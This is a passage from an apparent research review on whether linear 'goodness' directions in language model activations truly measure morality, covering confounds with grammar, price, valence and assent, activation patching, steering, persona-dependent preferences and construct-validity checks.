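Morality did not affect judgments of grammar or price in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6. The same was true of some open models, including GLM-4.5, Kimi K2.5 and both sizes of GPT-OSS. In GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, morality affected judgments of price but not grammar. Cho and colleagues write that no closed model confused morality with grammar, but this can't include GPT-3.5, whose value of 0.56 is the highest in their results. The number of parameters was almost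 uncorrelated with the confusion over grammar (0.03) and over price (−0.08).

The effect also depends on the prompt. Cho and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt on 11 open models with a significant effect on grammar and 19 models with a significant effect on price. When the models reasoned step by step before rating, the effect on grammar disappeared in all 11 models and the effect on price in 15 of the 19. Adding a definition of the quality removed the effect on grammar in 5 models and the effect on price in 14. Adding sample ratings rarely helped, and in Qwen2.5 7B it raised the correlation between morality and grammar to 0.72. These models evidently can tell the qualities apart, but they mix them when they answer without reasoning first. A researcher who uses a model's ratings as a second measure of goodness, alongside a direction, should therefore let the model reason before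 it rates.

### Scores inside the models

Cho and colleagues then looked for the same confusion in the activations, using difference-of-means directions for morality, grammar and price. To check the moral direction, they projected 464 scenarios from five published studies onto it, such as someone pushing an amputee in front of a train out of discomfort. In each model they checked, the scores correlated significantly with people's moral ratings. None of the three directions correlated with people's ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather.

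This is good evidence that the moral direction is not arbitrary, but nobody would expect a moral direction to measure control qualities such as the size of animals. The 464 scenarios also didn't vary pleasantness or social approval independently of moral value, so a direction that measures one of those would probably have passed the test.

On the crossed sentences, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar scores peaked at 0.75 at layer 21. At that layer, the number of grammatical errors did not significantly affect the moral score, but a sentence's moral content explained more of the variation in the grammar score than its grammar did.

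The asymmetry does not hold at every layer. In this model, grammar had a significant effect on the moral score at 14 of 27 layers, before any correction for the number of tests. At most of the later layers this effect was far weaker than that of morality, but at layers 9 to 11 grammar explained more of the moral score than morality did. A moral direction can therefore respond mainly to morality at one layer and strongly to grammar at another, so a study that reports only one layer may be reporting the best or the worst result.

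Cho and colleagues suggest that moral scores are cleaner because training emphasizes moral judgment. A simpler explanation may be that the sentences differ much more in morality than in grammar. Suppose an activation is *m* times a moral direction plus *g* times a grammar direction, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.2. The scores are then

moral score = *m* + 0.2*g* and grammar score = *g* + 0.2*m*

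If *m* varies five times as much as *g*, the grammar score depends equally on grammar and morality, and correlates at 0.71 with each. The moral score correlates at only 0.04 with grammar. The two scores correlate at 0.73 with each other, close to the observed 0.75. The overlap between the directions is the same for both scores, but it noticeably affects only the score for the quality that varies less. Something like this could well be happening, because the 17 acts range from donating a kidney to killing a crowd, while the grammar ranges only from no errors to about four. If so, grammar may affect the moral score much more in a sample of everyday acts that differ little in morality.

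The results for price are harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and price scores correlated at 0.37 in an early layer but at −0.80 at layer 17, where the price direction gave higher scores to sentences about worse acts. The model's price ratings were always higher for objects near good acts, so the price score at layer 17 can't simply reflect those ratings. Two other models also had positive correlations in some layers and negative ones in others.

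The base versions of three models showed the same confusion, so chat training did not create it. Cho and colleagues suspect that it arises because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike. The activations of closed models are not public, so they used embedding models from OpenAI and Google as substitutes. They built the directions from contrasting phrases such as "well written" and "poorly written". In OpenAI's embedding model, the grammar score correlated more strongly with people's moral ratings (0.68) than with their grammar ratings (0.14). This suggests that GPT-5.4 might have a similar overlap that its ratings don't show, but the evidence is indirect because an embedding model is a different network.

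### Reversing the moral direction

To find out whether the overlap affects what models do, Cho and colleagues changed the activations while the models rated the sentences. Ordinary ablation of the moral direction had no reliable effect even on moral ratings. They therefore subtracted twice as much:

*h* − 2(*v* · *h*)*v*

This reverses the sign of the moral score rather than removing it, so a sentence with a score of 3 gets −3. Doing this in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Two other models gave similar results. Ratings of animal size and the other control qualities did not change.

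The improvement is good evidence that moral content was interfering with the other judgments. But the moral ratings still agreed fairly well with people's after the reversal, so the model must also carry moral information outside this direction. That could explain why reversal worked better than removal. If a bad act lowers a grammar rating partly through this direction and partly through others, removing this direction leaves the effect of the others, while reversing it can cancel that effect. In that case the direction is only one part of how the model represents morality, and its score would miss the rest.

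### Separating morality from valence

The 17 acts also differ in valence, or how pleasant they are to read about. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of the original sentences for morality and valence correlated at 1.00, so the original experiment can't show which of the two contaminates the grammar and price ratings. Cho and colleagues ran two follow-ups to find out.

The first used 17 morally neutral scenes, from sinking into a hot bath on a cold day to finding a dead rat behind a cupboard, and crossed them with grammar and price as before. If valence caused the original effect, pleasant scenes should also get higher ratings for grammar and price.

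For grammar, valence had a significant effect in only one of the 11 models that had confused morality with grammar. The average correlation across those models was 0.18 for valence and 0.37 for morality. For price, valence had a significant effect in 8 of 19 models. In three of those 8, the effect was larger than that of morality, including Qwen2.5 7B, where the correlation was 0.85 for valence and 0.73 for morality. Valence probably varied less in the new scenes than in the old ones, since a dead rat is much less awful than a massacre, and that alone would make its effect look smaller.

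For the second follow-up, they wrote sentences that combine good acts with bad luck and bad acts with good luck. In one, a market trader sells almost nothing all morning but runs after an old man who has overpaid by twenty. In the other, the trader sells out by noon and puts the old man's extra money in the till. Claude Opus 4.8 rated both versions 5.0 for valence, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. Over the whole set, the correlation between morality and valence fell to 0.57 for the grammar sentences and 0.67 for the price sentences.

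On these sentences, Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still correlated with its grammar ratings at 0.38, or 0.30 with valence held constant. The correlation with price ratings was 0.45, or 0.46 with valence held constant. This supports the view that moral content has its own effect. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the valence ratings came from another model and contain some error, so holding them constant does not remove all the influence of valence.

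Both follow-ups used the models' ratings, so they test what contaminates judgments of grammar and price, but not whether the moral direction itself separates morality from valence. A direct test would be to project the two versions of the market trader's morning onto that direction, which should score them differently if it measures goodness and alike if it measures valence.

### One axis for good and true

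Lu and colleagues found an even broader overlap. They asked Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answered. The first principal component of these activations, which they call the judgment axis, accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers.

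Lu and colleagues then found a valence axis in the same way, by asking the model whether single words were positive or negative, and a truth axis, by asking whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong. Scores on the judgment axis correlated with scores on both the valence axis (0.964) and the truth axis (0.995). They conclude from these correlations that models represent "what is good" and "what is true" on one shared dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis.

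The axes are less alike than these correlations suggest. The judgment axis had a cosine similarity of 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis, or angles of about 56 and 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space this large would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the judgment axis is related to the other two but distinct from both.

Scores along different axes can correlate almost perfectly if the activations form two tight clusters. Suppose the activations before a "right" answer lie near +*d* and those before a "wrong" answer near −*d*. The scores along any axis *v* then lie near *v* · *d* and −*v* · *d*, so any two axes with a positive component along *d* give scores that correlate at nearly 1. The correlation of 0.995 therefore means that both axes separate the same two groups of alphabet statements. It is weak evidence that the axes would agree on statements that don't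 fall into two such groups.

The two groups seem to reflect the model's answers more than the truth. In seven of eight models, scores on the judgment axis predicted the model's own answers about the alphabet better than the correct answers. Gemma 2 9B answered only 51% of these questions correctly. Its scores perfectly separated the statements the model called "right" from those it called "wrong", but separated true statements from false ones at only 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This part of the axis is therefore better called "assent" than "truth".

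### Whether the answer format could produce the axis

All three tasks end with a choice between a positive and a negative answer, and the activations come from just before the model answers. The shared axis might therefore represent the answer the model is about to give instead of goodness, valence or truth.

Lu and colleagues varied the answer format, which makes it unlikely that the axis represents particular answer words, the simplest version of this explanation. The models answered with "A" or "B" in one task, "positive" or "negative" in another and "right" or "wrong" in the third. They also rated the value statements from 0 to 9, and the axis from this version had a similarity of 0.761 with the axis from the A/B version. Steering along the A/B axis shifted these ratings, as well as judgments of whether news headlines were positive, which the models gave as "M" or "N" or on a scale.

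They also asked the model to choose between two words without giving it anything to judge. Steering changed its choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on its choice between words like "apple" and "banana". The axis therefore influences choices even when there is no claim to accept, and it is not just a tendency to pick the first option. But words like "correct" are pleasant and also express assent, so this test does not fully separate the two.

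The results don't rule out a more general version of the explanation, in which the axis represents accepting or rejecting whatever the prompt puts forward. In every judgment task, accepting went with the positive end of the scale. Separating the two would require questions where the model has to say yes to something bad, and the experiment included none.

| Question | Expected answer | Score if the axis tracks goodness | Score if the axis tracks assent |
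|---|---|---|---|
| Is it right to rescue a drowning child? | Yes | High | High |
| Is it wrong to rescue a drowning child? | No | High | Low |
| Is it right to poison a well? | No | Low | Low |
| Is it wrong to poison a well? | Yes | Low | High |

Only the two questions with "wrong" can distinguish a direction that measures goodness from one that measures assent. If every question asked whether an act is right, the correlation between goodness and assent would be near 1 in any model that answers sensibly.

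Other results fit the assent reading well. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards a wrong answer, the models often gave a false argument for it. One claimed that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". This also happened on factual questions in all eight models. If the axis controls whether a model says yes, and the model's reasoning follows its answer, steering would produce these false arguments whether or not the axis had anything to do with goodness.

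### Verdicts crossed with rules and consequences

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) varies whether an act is acceptable independently of the kind of reason the question mentions. Some questions cite a rule, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, and ask whether the act is acceptable in light of it. Others ask the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. Each kind of question has equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable acts, with 180 training examples in each of the four combinations.

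Shi trained one logistic probe to recognize the kind of question and another to recognize the verdict, using activations at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, scores along the first probe's direction correlated at 0.90 with the kind of question and 0.03 with the verdict. Scores along the second probe's direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the kind of question. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.03 with each other, and two other models gave similar results. Shi concludes that these models don't place rules and verdicts on a single scale of strictness.

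The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two labels were uncorrelated by design and each probe learned to follow its own label. Given how closely each score matched its label, the two scores could not have correlated above about 0.27 even if everything else in them had been identical. The result does show that the activations contain enough information to tell the kind of question apart from the verdict. But the text contains enough information too, since a classifier that only counted words recognized the kind of question perfectly on the benchmark's test examples.

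Shi therefore wrote 32 new questions with different wording. The probe classified 19 of them (59%) correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing. A hand-made list of keywords classified 75% correctly. Shi also points out that the original questions of each kind came from a different mix of datasets, so the probe could partly identify the kind of question from its source. Shi claims only that models are sensitive to the style of a moral question, not that they reason by rules or consequences.

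The steering results also cast doubt on how separate the directions are. Scores along the question direction hardly correlate with the verdict, but on acceptable acts with rule-based questions, steering along that direction changed the log-odds of an "acceptable" answer by 2.0, compared with 1.1 for the verdict direction. Ablating either direction had almost no selective effect, which suggests that the model also stores the same information elsewhere.

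Of the two directions, the verdict direction is the better candidate for a goodness direction because it separates acceptable acts from unacceptable ones whether the question mentions a rule or an outcome. But every activation comes from just before the model says whether an act is acceptable, so the direction could just as easily represent that the model is about to say "yes".

### Emotion added to moral cases

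In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to the description of an act without changing the act itself. For example, "Completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", or the same sentence with "sadness" in place of "relief". They used six positive and six negative emotions, and seven models rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 7.

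On 4,678 disputed cases from Reddit, positive emotions usually raised the ratings and negative ones usually lowered them. Qwen3 8B was the most sensitive, with average shifts of +1.21 for positive emotions and −1.15 for negative ones. The shifts were +0.12 and −0.24 for GPT-5.1. For Gemini 3 Flash, positive emotions also lowered the ratings, with shifts of −0.12 and −0.17.

Saim and Jiang used a second dataset to count reversals. It contains groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, someone expects a boyfriend to take them to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because they cheated on him. The researchers gave all four claims the same emotion and checked whether the average ratings of the reasonable and unreasonable pairs changed order. With a negative emotion, the order changed in 20% of the groups for Llama 3.1 8B and in 3% to 4% for GPT-5.1,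 Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 30B.

The 20% is therefore the highest figure for any model, and it counts changes of order within groups, not verdicts on single acts. The definition also includes groups where the emotion corrected an order that the model had wrong at first. Some changes may be noise, since a model can also change the order of two close claims when it rates them a second time.

The comparison with people is limited. Four people rated 100 of the Reddit cases. Their average rating was 3.82 without an added emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one, and only one of the four showed the models' pattern. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't shift systematically with valence. But an average from four raters could easily be inaccurate, and individual shifts for negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to +0.85. The raters did not see the groups of reasonable and unreasonable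 claims, so the 20% can't be compared with a human figure.

The prompt may also have given the models more reason to respond to the emotion. It showed the original and both emotional versions together and told the models to consider how much the added emotion changed the act's acceptability, which may have implied that their answers should change.

Emotion is also sometimes relevant to morality. Remorse is unpleasant, but it raised acceptability in most of the models and for all four people, presumably because a remorseful person recognizes that they did wrong. Some sentences began with "Out of compassion", which states a motive, and many moral theories hold that motives matter. When Saim and Jiang left out relief and remorse, the remaining shifts followed valence more closely. The test would be cleaner if the emotion came from something unrelated to the act, such as the weather or a football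 result.

### Where the results clash

Some of these findings seem to conflict even for the same model. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 8B's moral ratings correlated at 0.98 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.05 with their grammar ratings. Yet of the models Saim and Jiang tested, Qwen3 8B's moral ratings changed most when an emotion was added. The most likely reason is that the way people talk about morality has much more to do with feelings than with grammar or price. The cases matter too, because a rating of mass murder is harder to change than a rating of a family argument. A model can therefore pass a discriminant test against grammar but fail one against emotion, so a good result with one quality should not replace tests of the others.

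Cho and colleagues found that moral content affected Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings even with valence held constant. In the same model, projections onto Lu and colleagues' judgment axis and valence axis correlated at 0.992. This correlation does not count against Cho and colleagues' finding, because it comes from judgments of words such as "gain" and "loss". None of these words is good but unpleasant in the way a painful sacrifice is, so the test could not separate morality from valence.

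Shi found separate directions where Lu and colleagues found a shared one, again with some of the same models. Their methods made these results almost inevitable. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most, and just before a model answers a yes-or-no question, that direction probably reflects the answer. A probe trained on crossed labels learns to ignore the other label. The studies also crossed different variables. Shi separated the verdict from the kind of reason but not from assent, so Shi's verdict direction and the judgment axis of Lu and colleagues could be largely the same.

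The choice of training sentences also explains why Shi's scores were cleaner than those of Cho and colleagues. Shi trained probes on crossed sentences, while Cho and colleagues built each direction from its own set of sentences and used crossed sentences only as a test, which their grammar and price directions failed. A researcher who wants a goodness direction that ignores valence could likewise train a probe on acts that cross goodness with valence. The researcher should then test the probe on new crossed acts with different wording, since Shi's probe for the kind of question did little better than chance when the wording changed.

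## Intervention studies of what moral directions do in the model

A direction's scores can separate moral value from grammar, price and even pleasantness without the model using the direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats the combination of reading a direction and steering along it as a stronger test than either alone. Interventions show whether a direction meets Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" standard, and which judgments depend on it.

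Cronbach and Meehl recommended similar evidence, which they called studies of process. In one of their examples, a psychologist looked at how people worked through a Navy aptitude test and found that it required both spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. With a language model, an experimenter can also change a single step and rerun the rest.

Almost any large change to the activations affects the output, so steering results need a comparison with random directions. Shi steered along the direction that separates rule-based from consequence-based questions, which changed the log-odds of the answer by 1.72 on average. Two random directions changed them by 0.78 and 0.64, about 40% as much, so only part of the effect was specific to the direction. Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction for each moral foundation from OLMo-2 7B and found that this hurt the model more on text about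 that foundation than on text about the others. The study didn't include a comparison with random directions, so Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the effect is specific to the foundation. It is similarly unclear whether the effects Yu and colleagues got by steering along foundation directions are specific to those directions.

### Moral content, any norm, or the word "morally"

A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral issue, requires a judgment by some norm, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these three features. Liga and colleagues separated them in 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

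Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Pairs about other norms include greeting or avoiding the host of a party, and trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion. Descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought, involve no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept the 227 whose ratings fit the intended category: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

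Each phrase appeared in one prompt that ended in "is morally" and another that ended in "is". The model's verdict was the total probability it gave to 14 positive next words, such as "justified", minus the total for 14 negative ones.

Liga and colleagues then measured the effect of each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used *activation patching*, which has four steps:

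1. Run the model on "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the same sentence with "Mocking", but replace the output of one head with the recorded one.
3. Measure how far the verdict on mocking moves toward the verdict on comforting.
4. Repeat this for every other head.

If copying one head's output makes mocking look much better, that head carries information that matters for the verdict. But the size of the effect can't show that a head is specifically moral. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral control pairs, because the effects of nearly all heads were larger there. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair:

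share of head *h* = |*e*ₕ| / (|*e*₁| + |*e*₂| + …)

Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 on a moral pair and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 on a pair about manners. The first head's effect is twice as large on the moral pair as on the manners pair, but it accounts for 50% of the total effect on each pair, so it is no more specialized in morality than the other heads.

In each model, the main test used ten heads that Liga and colleagues had selected earlier using 73 other moral pairs. The three readings predict different shares for these heads.

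| What the heads respond to | Prompt with "morally" | Prompt without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms | Same pattern |
| Any normative judgment | Equal shares on moral pairs and pairs about other norms, smaller on descriptive pairs | Same pattern |
| The word "morally" | Equal shares on all pairs | No more than random heads |

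Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio of the heads' share on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% CI 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (97.5% CI 0.84 to 0.96). Without the word, the heads' share was still four to five times that of ten random heads, so they do more than detect the word. Of the three readings, "any normative judgment" fits best.

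The original search compared moral pairs with neutral ones, so it could have picked out general heads and missed specifically moral ones. Liga and colleagues therefore also selected heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the pairs about other norms. Heads selected on moral pairs favored moral pairs no more than heads selected on other norms favored those norms, at least when the prompt included the word "morally" and opened with the two example sentences used in the main prompts. Patching one head at a time could still miss heads that matter only in combination.

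Even "any normative judgment" may be too narrow a description of what these heads respond to. Their share was about a fifth larger on pairs about non-moral norms than on descriptive pairs, which were all about things. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on pairs about non-moral norms. With the word, it was about halfway between the shares for descriptive pairs and non-moral norms. Winning a raffle is pleasant but isn't virtuous conduct, so these heads may respond to valence as much as to norms.

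These heads contribute to the models' judgments. Replacing their outputs with average values removed a median of 23% of the difference between the better and worse versions of moral pairs, and 28% for pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. Most of the moral judgment remained, much as it did when Cho and colleagues reversed a moral direction. When the models had to choose between two options labeled A and B, replacing these heads' outputs had more effect than doing so for every random set of heads in only six or seven of the 14 models. A component's effect on verdicts in words may therefore not carry over to choices between options.

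### One direction for verdicts and another for the kind of norm

Liga and colleagues also computed a difference-of-means direction from the pairs about non-moral norms, pointing from unacceptable to acceptable versions. Adding it at the last token raised the verdicts on moral, other normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models, by 40% to 240% of the usual difference between the two versions of a pair. The cosine between a direction computed only from moral pairs and one computed only from pairs about non-moral norms was 0.72 to 0.94 (an angle of about 20 to 44 degrees).

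This is a serious problem for the usual way of building a goodness direction. A researcher could build one from good and bad acts in the same way, steer along it, and see moral verdicts change as predicted, even though sentences about party manners and hedge-trimming would have given a similar direction with a similar effect.

Liga and colleagues added the direction late in the network, just before the model gives its verdict, so it might only make positive words more likely. That explanation is less plausible for the similar judgment axis that Lu and colleagues studied. They asked Qwen2.5 14B to evaluate controversial statements critically in open-ended text, and steering along the axis changed the arguments as well as the conclusion. The axis therefore affects more than the choice of an answer word, though it could still represent assent.

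The models also represent which norm applies. When Liga and colleagues gave them phrases ending in "is a matter of" to complete, the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five categories. The researchers also built a direction for moral words in eight of the smaller models and removed it, which had a small, specifically moral effect. In seven of the eight, the difference between the better and worse versions of moral pairs shrank by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts changed less or not at all.

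The category could be read from many places where it had no special role. A classifier identified the norm from the output of the ten selected heads 83% of the time, and did equally well with ten random heads. A researcher who only trained probes might have concluded that the selected heads specialize in moral content.

Adding another direction, which runs from non-moral norms toward moral content, made the models more likely to call something a matter of morality but lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase. This shows how different a direction for moral topics can be from a direction for goodness.

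The cue word explains most of the features that Liga and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders. In one set from Llama-3.2-1B, the average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Changing the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally" raised their average to 0.096, and changing the last word of the moral prompts to "typically" lowered theirs to 0.007. Anyone who builds a moral direction by comparing prompts that end in "morally" with neutral prompts that end differently risks finding a direction for the word "morally".

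### A direction from a person's moral history

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, found stronger signs of a specifically moral effect. They described a person's past conduct to eight models and asked each model to act as that person in an unrelated decision, such as whether to return all, half or none of €30 credited by mistake. They took the direction from the mean activation for neutral histories to the mean for good ones. Adding it to the activations for prompts with a neutral history raised the probability of the most moral choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4.

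For comparison, La Cava and Tagarelli built a direction from histories that were favorable but had nothing to do with morality. The moral direction changed choices more in 14 of 16 comparisons, which suggests that valence isn't the whole explanation. However, they chose where in the model to steer partly by looking for a place where favorable non-moral histories had less effect, and then steered with both directions at that place. They measured the results on separate examples, so the moral direction does have the advantage at that place, but the comparison direction might do better at another. They didn't test histories of prudence or good manners, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding that moral and other norms share components.

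In seven of the eight models, the layer chosen for steering differed from the one where scores best separated good from neutral histories. A study that validates a direction at the layer with the most accurate scores may therefore not be validating what the model relies on most.

### Preferences that change with the persona

A direction could also track what the model prefers to do. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two models choose which task to complete from pairs, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a story. They used the choices to estimate how strongly each model prefers each of 6,000 tasks (the task's utility), then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. The probe's predictions on new tasks correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. They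 call the probe's direction the preference vector.

In Gemma, adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 at one end of the range tested to 0.99 at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

By default, both models act as a helpful assistant that dislikes harmful tasks, so the preference vector gives harmful tasks low scores. It would therefore pass many of the tests proposed for a goodness direction. To tell preference from goodness, an experimenter has to change what the model prefers without changing which acts are good. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same strategy for people, which is to induce a change and check whether the test detects it.

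Gilg and colleagues did this with persona prompts. One describes a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and includes the line "You have no redeeming qualities and you know it." Such a person can tell good from bad and prefers the bad, so a score that measures goodness shouldn't change under this prompt. In Gemma, benign answers had scored 4.52 higher than harmful ones on the preference vector, but under the evil persona harmful answers scored 1.15 higher. A simpler prompt, "you adore cheese", raised the scores of tasks about cheese in close agreement with the model's choices, although loving cheese doesn't make those tasks morally better.

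The evil persona also seems to use some of the same representation as the assistant. A probe trained on the assistant's choices, when applied to activations from the evil persona, predicted that persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have produced a slightly negative correlation. Steering along the assistant's vector also controlled the choices of all six personas tested. It could make the evil persona choose a benign task, so the vector doesn't simply strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

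The sharing is only partial. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance. Across pairs of other personas, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the active persona. The reversal for harmful answers occurred only in Gemma, and only when Gilg and colleagues read the score after the model's answer. In Qwen, and in Gemma when they read the score after the user's message, the difference shrank without changing sign. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen. Probes also hardly transferred between the assistant and a version of Qwen that the researchers had trained to be sadistic, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05.

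Still, these results raise the serious possibility that any goodness direction tested only on a model in its default role measures what the model prefers instead. To check this, a researcher can compute the direction as usual, then read its scores under the evil persona and the cheese prompt. If the scores change with the persona's preferences, the direction tracks preference. If they stay the same while the model's choices change, the direction is much less likely to be tracking preference.

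The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. In Gemma, telling the model that it is a compulsive liar reversed which of the two scored higher. Preference and assent may therefore overlap inside the model, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the other.

### Correct answers by the wrong route

Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that how a model reaches an answer matters even when the answer is correct. Researchers who use language models to label texts for properties such as moral concern usually validate the labels by comparing them with human ones. Pita argues that agreement shows only that the model labels reliably. A model can reach the right label through something that merely correlates with the property, without testing any of the conditions that define it. Pita calls such an instrument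 "theory-naive".

In one of Pita's examples, ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts of speed dates how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the humans' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and the humans both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. Checking the ratings against an outcome revealed this shared mistake, but there is no such outcome for moral ratings.

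Pita's remedy is to break a construct into the parts its theory specifies. To count as expressing the moral foundation of care, for example, a text must present a being as suffering, treat the suffering as morally relevant and take a stance toward it. A model answers a separate question about each part and quotes the words that support its answer. A stated rule then combines the answers. Researchers can then see whether the label depended on the right parts or only on words like "harm". The paper outlines this method and leaves a full demonstration to later work.

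Pita's demand seems reasonable for a goodness direction, although a critic could object that good instruments don't have to follow a theory. A mercury thermometer, for example, works without representing the motion of molecules. But temperature makes mercury expand, whereas a goodness score comes from a description of an act. The score can depend on the act's goodness only through the features that make the act good or bad, such as harm, consent and intention, or through something correlated with them.

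Interventions can test a goodness direction more directly than questions to the model can. For example, an experimenter could write two descriptions of an operation that differ only in whether the patient agreed to it, then copy the activations at the words about consent from one description into the other. If the goodness score doesn't change, the direction doesn't reflect consent, which most moral theories treat as relevant. Liga and colleagues used a similar contrast in pairs such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. Removing small groups of neurons that had seemed specifically moral weakened both judgments about equally in most cases, so the neurons responded more to the situation than to who would be harmed.

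This kind of test depends on the chosen list of parts. Pita accepts that a mistaken theory would produce an instrument that correctly measures the wrong construct.

### What a used direction represents

Steering can also succeed without reproducing anything the model normally does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in activation in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. When scaled down to the natural size, they did almost nothing. These were only two cases, and the researchers chose them because steering worked well in them. Even so, a large steering effect doesn't show that the model normally makes its judgments by moving along the steered direction.

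Shih and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which later steps must use the changed value according to its meaning. They trained models to track a hidden value through a series of moves and then altered that value inside the model. On the next move, the model continued correctly from the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. To apply this test to goodness, an experimenter could raise an act's score and then tell the model that the act was an accident. If the model uses the score as goodness, it should rate the outcome as better without giving the agent much more credit, whereas a general push toward positive words would raise both the rating and the credit.

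But the rules for continuing from a hidden value are exact, and moral theories disagree about the rules for goodness. Interventions also can't show which of a direction's scores are mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the view that an internal state gets its content from its causal role, and requires that a state that represents something can also misrepresent it. Suppose a direction gives a high score to returning a fugitive to slavery, in a model trained on text whose writers mostly approve of doing so. The score is a mistake if the direction represents goodness, but correct if it represents what people call good. Patching, ablation and steering would give the same results in both cases, because they reveal only what causes the score and what the score causes.

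## Checks that an invalid measure should fail

Passing a test is strong evidence that a direction is valid only if invalid directions usually fail it. Suppose that 90% of valid goodness directions would pass. If 5% of invalid ones would also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a direction is valid by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If 60% of invalid ones would pass, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Nobody knows these rates for goodness directions, but researchers can learn about the rate for invalid ones by deliberately building invalid measures and checking how often they pass.

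### Questionnaires about nothing

The measurement specialist Andrew Maul tried this with questionnaires in 2017. Arias et al. (2020) describe his three studies and two of their own in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*. In Maul's first study, 400 people answered a standard questionnaire about whether intelligence can change, with "intelligence" replaced by the invented word "gavagai". One item was "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". His second study used items made of pseudo-Latin filler text, and his third used items that had only a number and no statement.

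| Items | Cronbach's alpha | Common variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about "gavagai" | 0.91 | 99%, by two correlated factors |
| Pseudo-Latin | 0.96 | 92%, by one factor |
| Numbers only | 0.96 | 98%, by one factor |

Cronbach's alpha is the usual estimate of a questionnaire's reliability. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

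Eight items that correlate at 0.75 on average have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96. If each person ticks roughly the same box for every item, the items will correlate about that strongly whatever their content.

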